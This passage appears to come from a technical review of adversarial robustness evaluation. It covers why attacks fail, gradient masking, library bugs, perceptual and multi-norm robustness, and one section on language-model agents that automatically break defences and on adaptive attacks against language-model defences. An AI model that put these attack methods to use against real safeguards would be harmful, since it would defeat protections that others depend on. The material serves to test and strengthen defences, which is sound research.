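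Dai and colleagues report nine measures of image quality, which rank the attacks differently. The attack OPS scores better than the attack MDCSMI on LPIPS (0.293 against 0.343) and three other measures, but worse on the remaining five. One of those five is DISTS, which, like LPIPS, compares the features of a neural network. Replacing LPIPS with DISTS could therefore reverse an evaluator's conclusion about which attack distorts images more. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that none of the nine measures coincides with human perception, and they ran no study with people to decide between them.

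## How attacks fail and make a model look robust

Perceptual PGD left a model with 61.5% accuracy, but PWCF found an adversarial example for every image on the same model. Only the quality of the search can explain the difference. Evaluators of ℓp robustness have faced this problem for longer, and they learned most about its causes from defences whose published accuracy later collapsed.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-examined seven defences of this kind. They repeated each original evaluation on 100 test images, looked for the fault in the attack, repaired it and ran the attack again. They also tried Auto-PGD with two loss functions. The table gives the accuracy under each attack, in per cent.

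| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

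The two Auto-PGD runs used different losses, and neither loss was reliable alone. The better run did about as well as the repaired attack on four defences, but it left accuracy 12 to 50 points too high on the other three (k-winners-take-all, random transformations and JPEG compression).

Pintor and colleagues chose these defences because other researchers had already shown that their evaluations were wrong, so the table can't be used to estimate how common such faults are. For comparison, they also attacked an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, whose accuracy under attack was 0% and 48% respectively. The tests for faulty attacks detected no problems in either case.

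### Stopping too early

The simplest fault is stopping the search too early. In the earlier example of PGD on the two-pixel classifier, the fourth step caused the error, so an evaluator who allowed only three steps would have counted the input as robust.

The ensemble-diversity defence combines several networks and trains them to differ from one another. Its developers tested it with ten steps of PGD. When Pintor and colleagues repeated that test, accuracy was 48%, but with 100 steps it fell to zero.

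AutoAttack's default of 100 iterations can also be too few to find the best solution. Liang and colleagues showed this with long runs of Auto-PGD and FAB on 88 CIFAR-10 and 85 ImageNet-100 images. They suspected that even their limits of 500 and 1,000 iterations were sometimes too low.

This is evidence of better objective values, but not necessarily of more successful attacks. When FAB finds a smaller distance, for example, robust accuracy changes only if the distance drops from above the budget to within it. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an improvement from 0.040 to 0.035 has no effect, while one from 0.033 to 0.030 means the image no longer counts as robust. Robey and colleagues' 30-step attacks nearly matched AutoAttack, which suggests that late iterations change few predictions on leading CIFAR-10 models. But late improvements still matter to an evaluator who reports robustness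 radii, because each one lowers the measured radius for an image.

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations and checking that the attack's success rate does not rise. They expect gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but cite one case that needed a million. Pintor and colleagues' test uses a single run. It tracks the best loss so far and flags the attack if the last ten iterations contributed at least 1% of the total improvement. For example, if the loss improved by 2.0 over the whole run and by 0.1 in the last ten iterations, those iterations contributed 5%, so the attack needs to run for longer.

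### Gradient masking

An attack's loss may stop improving because the search has finished or because the gradient no longer gives it a useful direction. Defensive distillation causes the second problem by training a network whose outputs saturate, which makes the gradient of cross-entropy numerically zero. The original attack left accuracy at 95%, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left it at 99%. When Pintor and colleagues computed the loss directly from the scores, accuracy fell to 1%, so the choice of loss accounted for almost all of the apparent robustness.

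In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several published defences owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking, which they called "obfuscated gradients". They distinguished three forms. Shattered gradients come from operations that have no useful derivative, stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, and vanishing or exploding gradients come from computations that make the gradient extremely small or large.

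Rounding is a simple way to shatter a gradient. Suppose both pixels of the example image are 0.5, and a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before the two-pixel classifier computes its score. A tiny change does not alter the rounded image, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. But lowering both pixels by slightly more than 0.05 makes them round to 0.4, which lowers the score by 0.7, from 0.5 to −0.2. The ℓ∞ radius was 0.071 without the rounding, so the defence makes the classifier easier to fool even though it makes PGD fail.

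Athalye and colleagues dealt with such operations by replacing only their derivatives. The attack runs the real defence to compute the prediction but uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If an operation changes the image only slightly, as rounding does, the approximation can treat the operation's output as equal to its input. In the example, this gives PGD the correct direction.

A gradient can also exist but be useless. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A very small change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down, and its slope at one point is little help in predicting the loss nearby. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues compute the loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 and flag the model if the loss differs by 10% or more on average. Their repaired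 attack averaged the loss over 2,000 nearby points at each step. This and other repairs lowered accuracy under attack from 67% to 9%. Their tests still found faults in the attack on some images, so the true figure may be lower.

Another warning sign is a gradient-free attack that beats the gradient-based ones. An attacker who knows the gradients can do everything that one without them can do, so Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as strong evidence of masking. In the earlier table of AutoAttack results, Square Attack beat every gradient-based attack on the model listed under Xiao's name, which uses k-winners-take-all. RobustBench now flags an evaluation when Square Attack finds lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks do.

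Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing gradient-based and gradient-free attacks image by image, because averages can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred images, and testing the defended model on adversarial examples made for a similar undefended one. None of these checks is conclusive. A defence that hides its scores can defeat Square Attack too, and gradient-free attacks do badly against models that make random choices.

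### Randomness in the defence

Some defences transform each image at random before classifying it. The gradient that an attack computes for one random transformation may point in a poor direction for the next, so the attack keeps changing direction. Averaging the gradient over independent draws reduces this noise by the square root of the number of draws, or about 14 times for 200 draws. Against the random-transformation defence in the table, Pintor and colleagues averaged over 200 samples at each step and ran the search for longer, and accuracy fell from 32% to zero.

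Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the random choice, so that the defence applies the same transformation every time. If the attack still fails, randomness cannot be the reason, and the evaluator should look for another fault. Once the attack works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and measure how far the success rate falls.

Randomness in a defence also affects how many images a test counts as robust. Suppose a defence misclassifies an altered image in 40% of random draws. A test with one draw has a 60% chance of recording the image as robust. An attacker who can submit the same image five times has a 92% chance of at least one error, since 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. If the defence takes a majority vote over many draws, it will usually give the correct answer, and the attack has to raise the error rate above 50%. The threat model therefore has to include how many attempts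 an attacker gets and how the defence combines its answers.

These details mattered in recent evaluations of diffusion-based purification. This defence adds random noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The denoising is intended to remove the adversarial perturbation too, so that an ordinary classifier can label the result correctly. To attack the defence, the gradient has to pass back through many denoising steps. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, earlier evaluations used too few random draws and only approximate gradients. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both faults, the defence's robustness collapsed, even when the label was chosen by majority vote over several random draws. Their experiments covered only images, so purification for audio and text still needs the same test.

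### Errors and differences in the code

A well-designed attack can fail because of a fault in its code. In the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, the PGD program always returned the last image of its search. For 23 of the 100 images attacked, an earlier image in the search had fooled the classifier but the last one didn't. Keeping the successful images would have lowered accuracy under attack from 67% to about 44%. Pintor and colleagues found the same fault in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. They fix it by wrapping the attack in a short program that saves the best image found so far.

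AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless if the evaluator attacks the model directly. But an evaluator who runs AutoAttack on one model and tests the returned images on another will include unperturbed images, which makes the second model look more robust than it is.

To find out how much implementations differ, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. The code came from six libraries and from the attacks' own developers. They limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They report 815 experiments in total, although their counts for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650.

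They score each attack by its "optimality". First they combine all the attacks by taking, for every image, the smallest adversarial distance that any of them found. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this combined attack leaves no image correctly classified, and let a be the accuracy on unaltered images. If A is the area under one attack's robustness curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area for the combined attack, the score is

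(aε₀ − A) / (aε₀ − A*).

An attack that matches the combined one on every image scores 100%, and an attack that finds nothing within ε₀ scores zero.

Suppose the combined attack finds the five distances from the first section: 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06. Then a is 0.8, ε₀ is 0.06, and A* is the average distance, 0.028. If a single attack finds 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06, its area is 0.032 and its score is (0.048 − 0.032) / (0.048 − 0.028), or 80%. Cinà and colleagues average these scores over the models.

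For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored only about 26%. The toolbox version starts the search from five random points at each perturbation budget, while the original starts from one. The extra starts used up the limit of 2,000 passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. With unlimited computation, five starts should do at least as well as one, so the low score depends partly on that limit.

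A second gap appeared on ImageNet. Under ℓ2, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% for optimality, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9%. Under ℓ∞ the scores were 39.1% and 97.0%. Optimality measures how close an attack comes to the smallest known perturbations, so a 60-point gap does not mean that robust accuracy differs by 60 points. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss, but they did not run an experiment to isolate the cause. On CIFAR-10 the two versions gave similar results under both norms, so a test on that dataset alone would have missed the gap.

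The benchmark also independently tests developers' claims. PDPGD, the primal-dual attack of Matyasko and Chau, ranked first under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 with 93.2%. Its developers had also reported good results under ℓ0, but there it scored only 39.3%, compared with 98.4% for the leading attack.

Some faults crash the program and are easy to notice, but others appear only when the evaluator removes the limit on perturbation size. An attack should then always succeed, since it could replace the image with one from another class, so failures point to a fault in the attack or its settings. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack, run without a limit, succeeded on only 38% of images under ℓ1 and 43% under ℓ∞.

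Optimality is also limited, because the combined attack is only as good as the attacks in it. AttackBench includes a k-winners-take-all network but no gradient-free attacks, so even the smallest distances found for that model may be well above the true radii.

### Attacks that leave out the defence

An attack may converge without errors and still target the wrong model. The JPEG defence in the table compresses each image before classifying it. Compression has no useful gradient, so the original evaluation attacked the network without compression and then gave the altered images to the defended model, whose accuracy remained at 74%. Pintor and colleagues' test checks whether an image fools the undefended network but not the defended one, and this happened for 78% of the images. They then attacked the whole defence, approximating the gradient for the parts that blocked it, and accuracy fell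 to 1%.

The attack's loss also has to fit the defence. Deep neural rejection, for example, adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. An ordinary attack pushes the image out of its true class, but the image may end up in the rejection class, which counts as a failed attack. Pintor and colleagues changed the loss so that the attack avoided the rejection class, and ran it for more iterations. Accuracy fell from 75% to 3%.

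These repaired attacks are adaptive, meaning they take account of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluations without such attacks to be "of very limited utility". Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. All thirteen papers had attempted an adaptive evaluation, yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every defence, though no single strategy would have worked on all of them. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be carefully fitted to its defence.

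Checking an attack is easier to automate than designing one. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) alter a defended network slightly so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then run the attack on it. If the attack finds nothing, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. For eleven of thirteen published defences, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the attack used in the original evaluation failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken the defences passed. An attack that passes may still be too weak, because the planted adversarial example may be easier to find than those of the unaltered network.

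### Can AI agents design adaptive attacks?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether language-model agents can automate this work. The agents were given the code of 75 defences and asked to produce adversarial images. To collect realistic code, the researchers searched 612,495 papers, which yielded 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The other 24 defences came from a self-study course that presents known defences as short, clean exercises. Each agent received 1,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), and succeeded if it reduced a model's accuracy to less than half its normal value.

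In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and succeeded on 11 of the 51 implementations. Its progress shows where the others were lost:

| Stage | Implementations completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence in a usable form | 31 |
| Obtain gradients | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 |

Many of the failures were ordinary programming problems, which show little about whether designing an adaptive attack requires human judgement. For example, none of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in it. The last stage is more relevant, because the agent never found the right remedy when a model had misleading gradients. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' view.

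In the published version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (July 2025) report better results. An agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations, and an ensemble of agents broke 37%. The ensemble also broke 87% of the course exercises. Newer agents would probably do better.

Some of the remaining 63% may be genuinely robust defences rather than failures of the agents. To halve the accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the same ℓ∞ budget, an agent would have to find something that all earlier attacks had missed.

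Later work concerns language models, where the attacks alter text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks by people and programs fully or substantially broke twelve well-known defences. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly wrote and tested new attack algorithms, the best of which outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that any test of a defence should include at least this kind of automated search. Most of the gains came from combining and tuning parts of earlier attacks, and the agents did much worse without a library of those attacks. Their work was closer to improving general-purpose attacks automatically than to analysing one unfamiliar defence, though some of the new algorithms also worked on a model that the agents had not used to develop them.

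Agents have broken some research defences without help, so the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is no longer literally true. In March 2025, a run cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A successful agent produces images that anyone can check, but an agent's failure is weak evidence of robustness, like any other failed attack.

### Checks for other distances and transformations

Most of the tests above were developed for ℓp attacks, but several work for any threat model. The first is a feasibility check, in which the evaluator recomputes each final image's distance from the original, confirms that its pixels are within their limits, and runs the classifier on exactly that image. Without this step, an evaluator could have counted the over-budget images from the fast Lagrangian perceptual attack as successes. For a rotation or colour change, the evaluator checks that the settings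 are within their limits and recreates the image from those settings.

Convergence is also easy to check. With an iterative attack, the evaluator doubles the iteration limit and sees whether accuracy or the radii fall. A solver such as PWCF can instead report whether it has reached a stationary point, but a masked gradient can satisfy that condition immediately. For a search over a few settings, the equivalent check is to search a finer grid, like the one with 7,500 rotations and shifts.

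An evaluator can also test the search by enlarging the budget. Every adversarial example within a small budget is also within a larger one, so the number of successes should never fall as the budget grows. If it does, the search at the larger budget has missed examples already found at the smaller one. Accuracy should also fall to the level of guessing once the budget is large enough. Carlini and colleagues note that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so at that budget no classifier can do better than guessing. Under the version of LPIPS that Laidlaw and colleagues used, a budget of √10 includes every possible image.

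Rotations need more care, because even a full turn may not change a classifier's answer. A wider range should still produce at least as many errors, provided the new grid contains every angle in the old one. Suppose an evaluator tests 31 evenly spaced angles from −30° to 30°, then 31 from −60° to 60°. The spacing grows from 2° to 4° and the second grid omits 16 of the original angles, so the number of errors could fall even if the attack is working correctly.

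Restarting an attack from different points tests whether the result depends on where the search begins. Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more random starting points work well. Under a general distance, the evaluator can add random noise and shrink it until the image is within the budget. But every restart uses the same method, so they can all fail for the same reason. Even with ten random starts, PWCF failed with cross-entropy under ℓ∞, so changing the loss or the attack may be more informative than adding starts. Random sampling is also worth trying, since ten random rotations and shifts did better than 200 gradient steps.

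Finally, the evaluator runs the same attack on a model known to be weak, such as an ordinary network or the defended model with its defence removed. High accuracy on this control suggests a problem with the attack. Testing at only one large budget can miss such a problem. The original Wasserstein attack would have passed at a radius of 0.1 but not at 0.005, where better attacks fooled an ordinary network on far more images.

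## Whether robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over to others

If the perturbation budget exceeds an image's robustness radius, there are usually many adversarial examples, and the norm, the loss and the solver determine which one an attack returns. Any of them is enough to show that the model is not robust on that image, so the image's score is the same whichever one the attack finds. The choice may affect adversarial training, however, because the model is trained only on the perturbations that its training attack finds. Liang and colleagues argue that this is why models trained against one kind of attack often fail against another. The failures are well documented, but this explanation is harder to establish.

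### Many solutions to the same problem

The two-pixel classifier from the first section has an ℓ1 radius of 0.125 on the example image, where its score is 0.5. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.2, the perturbation (0, −0.2) lowers the score by 0.8, (−0.1, −0.1) lowers it by 0.7 and (−0.18, 0) by 0.54, so all three cause an error. Maximising the ordinary margin loss leads to (0, −0.2). PWCF caps that loss at 0.01, so all three perturbations have the same loss and it may stop at any of them. The minimum-radius problem can also have several solutions, but they all lie at the same distance from the original image.

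Common budgets are more than large enough to allow such alternatives. The usual ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, while the median ℓ1 radius that PWCF found for one robust model was 7.29.

Liang and colleagues conclude that evaluators should combine as many solvers as possible, but that robust accuracy may be impossible to measure accurately if there are infinitely many kinds of solution. That worry seems misplaced, because an evaluator needs only one solution per image, and an image with many solutions is easier to attack. Images are difficult to attack when their robustness radius is just below the budget, because few perturbations succeed there. In practice, adding PWCF to Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy only slightly.

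### Measuring how widely a perturbation spreads

Liang and colleagues compare solutions using the ratio ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂. If a perturbation changes a single pixel value by 0.5, both norms are 0.5 and the ratio is 1. If it spreads the same total evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ1 norm is still 0.5 but the ℓ2 norm falls to 0.5/√3,072, so the ratio is √3,072, or about 55. Since k equal changes give a ratio of √k, squaring the ratio gives an effective number of changed values. The highest possible ratio for a 224 × 224 colour image is about 388.

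Liang and colleagues computed the ratio for attacks on 500 ImageNet-100 images. They used a network without adversarial training so that every attack on the fixed-budget problem would produce an adversarial example. As expected, ℓ1 attacks gave the most concentrated perturbations and ℓ∞ attacks the most widely spread. Under the same norm, the choice of loss also affected how concentrated the perturbations were, more for PWCF than for Auto-PGD. PWCF's ratios varied more from image to image than Auto-PGD's, and on the minimum-radius problem they varied more than FAB's.

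These results show that solvers behave differently, but not that the differences affect robust accuracy, which was zero for this network under every attack.

### ℓ1 attacks with a limit on each pixel value

ℓ1 attacks tend to make a few large changes, but they may not need to. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and added a cap on the change to any single value. They tested caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 with three attacks on six ordinary models, which gives 18 combinations. The ℓ1 budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet.

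In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under some cap of 32/255 or lower. At the tightest cap that met this standard, the median attack kept 97% of its success rate, while its largest pixel change fell by 80% and its effective number of changed values nearly tripled. The table gives four of the results for Auto-PGD. Success rates are percentages of the images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

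| Dataset and model | Cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Effective number of changed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 2.5 times as many |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2/255 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 11 times as many |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 89.0 | 85.0 | 8 times as many |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 7 times as many |

On two of these models, the attack succeeded more often with the cap, even though the cap only reduces the set of perturbations it can use. The uncapped attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples. On the last model, a looser cap of 32/255 raised the success rate to 78.8%, so an evaluator who ran only the uncapped attack would have overstated robustness by at least 15 percentage points.

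The attack has to apply the cap during its search. When Shirian and colleagues clipped perturbations at 16/255 only after the search had finished, Auto-PGD's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 46.7%, compared with 92.2% when it searched within the cap. For FMN, a minimum-radius attack, the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%.

Against a model adversarially trained with ℓ1 perturbations, Auto-PGD kept nearly 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255. Against two models trained with ℓ∞ perturbations, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, it could not keep 95% under any cap. ℓ∞ training teaches a model to resist small changes to every value, so an attacker might well need large changes to a few. But SLIDE, another ℓ1 attack, kept at least 95% of its success on the same two models with caps of 64/255 and 4/255. Whether an attacker needs large changes to a few values therefore depends on the attack as well as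 the model.

### Conflicts between perturbation types

Training a model against several kinds of perturbation at once cannot always make it robust to all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, using an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the class label, and many weak features, each only slightly more likely to point to the right class than to the wrong one.

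Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can move the sum's mean from 200 to −200 by shifting every weak feature, but can barely affect the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can move the sum by at most 2.

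After the ℓ∞ attack, an input of class +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. After the ℓ1 attack, an input of class −1 looks the same. No classifier can label both correctly, so any classifier's error rates under the two attacks must average at least 50%, the error rate from giving every input the same label. Tramèr and Boneh prove a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature and hide it among the weak ones.

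They caution that real images are much more complicated than this task. The proof shows that a conflict can exist, but only experiments can show how large it is for a given dataset.

Their experiments compare training on the most damaging perturbation of each image with training on the perturbations from all the attacks. They measure the error rate against an attacker who picks the worst perturbation type for each image. Later papers usually report the complement, union accuracy, which is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack. If a model has 60% accuracy under ℓ1 and 60% under ℓ∞, its union accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

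On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, models trained to resist several types of perturbation were usually 5 to 10 points less accurate than models trained for one type. The exception was an MNIST model trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, which kept only about 50% accuracy. The way it learned to resist ℓ∞ attacks masked its gradients under the other norms, so the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training failed. The model seemed robust until Tramèr and Boneh tried gradient-free attacks.

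An attacker can also mix perturbation types, for example by using half the noise budget and half the rotation budget on one image. For two ℓp norms, mixing doesn't help against a linear classifier. If the full ℓ1 budget lowers the score by 0.6 and the full ℓ∞ budget by 0.8, half of each lowers it by at most 0.7. Tramèr and Boneh found much the same for neural networks on CIFAR-10. But mixing noise with rotations produced a stronger attack, so even union accuracy can overstate robustness to an attacker who combines them.

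*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) proposed a training attack called MSD, which tries a step for each norm at every iteration and takes the one that raises the loss most. To compare with Tramèr and Boneh's models, it repeated their evaluation without random restarts, and warns that restarts could lower the earlier figures.

### Attacks that the model has not seen

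A defender rarely knows every attack in advance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced ImageNet-UA, which tests ImageNet models against attacks absent from their training. It includes four new attacks, one of which later researchers adopted. That attack alters the frequency components that JPEG compression stores. Kang and colleagues found that existing defences gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks and that ℓ∞ tests measured only a narrow part of robustness.

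*MultiRobustBench* (2023) extended this idea to a leaderboard. It tests 16 defended models against 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. The types include ℓp attacks, spatial transformations and colour changes. Newer defences had improved average robustness, but in the worst case every model did worse than random guessing.

This worst-case result depends on the strongest attacks in the range. If some of them change what a picture shows, even a good classifier should fail. A model can also have a good average because it does well on many mild attacks, yet have no defence against a severe one.

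Robustness can also transfer better in one direction than in the other. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considered 21 attacks. It started from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 model and measured how further training against one attack changed robustness to the others. Training on ℓp attacks helped against most semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour or orientation, but training on most semantic attacks reduced ℓp robustness. The gains and losses added up to a small net loss of 0.355. However, training on pixel attacks reduced robustness to pixel attacks themselves, so some of the losses may come from unstable training rather than a real conflict between attacks.

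### Multi-norm results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have raised union accuracy, but only by a few points. *Robust CurveMoE* (August 2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them for each image. The table compares its union accuracy under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with that of two earlier methods.

| Dataset | MSD | ERMC | Robust CurveMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.21% | 15.86% | 18.23% |
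| ImageNet-100 | 35.84% | 37.52% | 39.65% |

On ImageNet-100, the new model correctly classifies 73.58% of unaltered images, but attacks under the three norms still make it misclassify almost half of those.

The choice of budgets matters as much for union accuracy as for single norms. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. Both sets use an ℓ1 budget of 12, but the ℓ2 budget is 0.5 or 1.5 and the ℓ∞ budget is 2/255 or 8/255. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 values completely, which gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3.5, or about seven times the smaller ℓ2 budget. The ℓ1 attack may therefore largely determine union accuracy when the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are small.

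The number of attacks can also be a misleading measure of a test's breadth. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains models against ℓ∞ attacks and tests them with AutoAttack under three norms. Because AutoAttack combines four attacks, the paper counts 12 types of attack, but they cover only three threat models.

*Auto-ART* reports that accuracy across ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench falls by 23.5 percentage points from ℓ∞ alone to the worst of several norms. This is the sum of a 12.3-point drop from ℓ∞ to the average over the norms and an 11.2-point drop from that average to the worst norm. The abstract describes the full 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but by the results section's figures that gap is 11.2 points. The paper also gives 23.5 points both as the mean for all ten models and as the drop for one of them.

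Even with the correct definition, the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The ℓ1 test uses one attack with budgets from 1 to 10, while the ℓ2 test uses two attacks with budgets from 0.1 to 2. *Auto-ART* does not explain how it combines results from different budgets. Larger ℓ1 budgets would have widened the gap, and stronger ℓ1 attacks might have too. The result supports the finding that ℓ∞-trained models are generally weaker under other norms, but 23.5 points is not a reliable estimate of how much weaker.

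### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to cover many kinds of perturbation with a single training method, perceptual adversarial training. It uses the fast Lagrangian attack to find adversarial images within a set LPIPS distance of the originals. One version computes LPIPS from the features of the model being trained, and another from those of a fixed AlexNet.

They tested the models on five attacks absent from perceptual training, using the medium budgets from their study of what people notice. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 in per cent.

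| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warps | Colour changes | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| Perceptual, own features | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

The ℓ∞ row shows how badly robustness can transfer. The model's accuracy was 55.7% under the ℓ∞ attack but only 3.7% under the ℓ2 attack, even though people noticed the two kinds of perturbation about equally often.

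Perceptual training more than doubled the best accuracy against all five attacks together. Its advantage over ℓ2 training comes from higher accuracy against warps and colour changes, since the two methods do about equally well against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks.

On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues compared perceptual training with training directly on all four test attacks (the same list without JPEG). Training directly on the most damaging attack for each image gave a union accuracy of 21.4%, and perceptual training with the model's own features gave 21.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images was also similar. Perceptual training used none of the test attacks and took about a quarter of the time.

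When Laidlaw and colleagues lowered the training budget from 0.5 to 0.4, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 4.9%. They argue that perceptual training works because different attacks produce similar LPIPS distances, even when their ℓp norms are far apart, so one budget can cover them all. With AlexNet features, the CIFAR-10 test attacks had an average distance of 1.13, close to that version's training budget of 1.0. The model had not been trained on these types of attack, but by this measure most were probably not much larger than the training perturbations.

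Training with LPIPS was meant to make a model resist perceptual attacks and, as a result, other attacks too. It evidently helps against other attacks, but it does not make the AlexNet version robust to LPIPS perturbations. PWCF later reduced that model's accuracy to zero at an LPIPS budget of 0.5.

### The dispute over the ℓ1 test

Liang and colleagues reject the claim that perceptual training generalises to unseen attacks. They ran an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 1,200 on two of Laidlaw and colleagues' ImageNet-100 models, one trained against ℓ2 attacks and one trained perceptually with AlexNet features. The attack reduced both models' accuracy to 0%. Laidlaw and colleagues had not tested any ℓ1 attack.

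Liang and colleagues do not explain why they chose an ℓ1 budget of 1,200. Laidlaw and colleagues list the same number as their medium ℓ2 budget, but on the 0–255 scale, which is equivalent to 4.7 on the 0–1 scale. The ℓ1 budget must be on the 0–1 scale, because on the 0–255 scale it would also be equivalent to a radius of 4.7. An ℓ1 ball of that radius lies inside the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, where both models keep about 41% accuracy, so the ℓ1 attack could not then have reduced their accuracy to zero.

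On the 0–1 scale, an ℓ1 budget of 1,200 is large. An attacker can change 1,200 of the image's 150,528 values by the full range, which gives an ℓ2 norm of about 35, more than seven times the medium ℓ2 budget. The attacker could instead change every value by about 2/255, which is within the medium ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ1 ball therefore contains both faint and very strong changes, and an attacker can use the strong ones.

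The radii that Liang and colleagues measured on the same perceptual model allow a rough comparison.

| Norm | Budget | Median radius found by PWCF | Budget divided by median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1,200 | 390.6 | 3.1 |
| ℓ2 | 4.7 | 6.88 | 0.7 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.6 |

Matching the other two ratios would require an ℓ1 budget between about 215 and 270. The model would then keep some accuracy, because more than half of the measured radii are larger than that budget. But setting budgets from a model's own radii hides its weaknesses, because a model that is fragile under ℓ1 would get an easier ℓ1 test. A fairer budget would be one at which people notice ℓ1 changes about as often as the others, but Laidlaw and colleagues' study did not include ℓ1 attacks.

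The 0% result shows that perceptual training does not protect against all ℓ1 perturbations up to 1,200. But both models score zero, so the test cannot support Liang and colleagues' claim that the perceptual model generalises no better than the ℓ2-trained one. To compare the models, an evaluator would need to test both at a lower budget or measure their ℓ1 radii.

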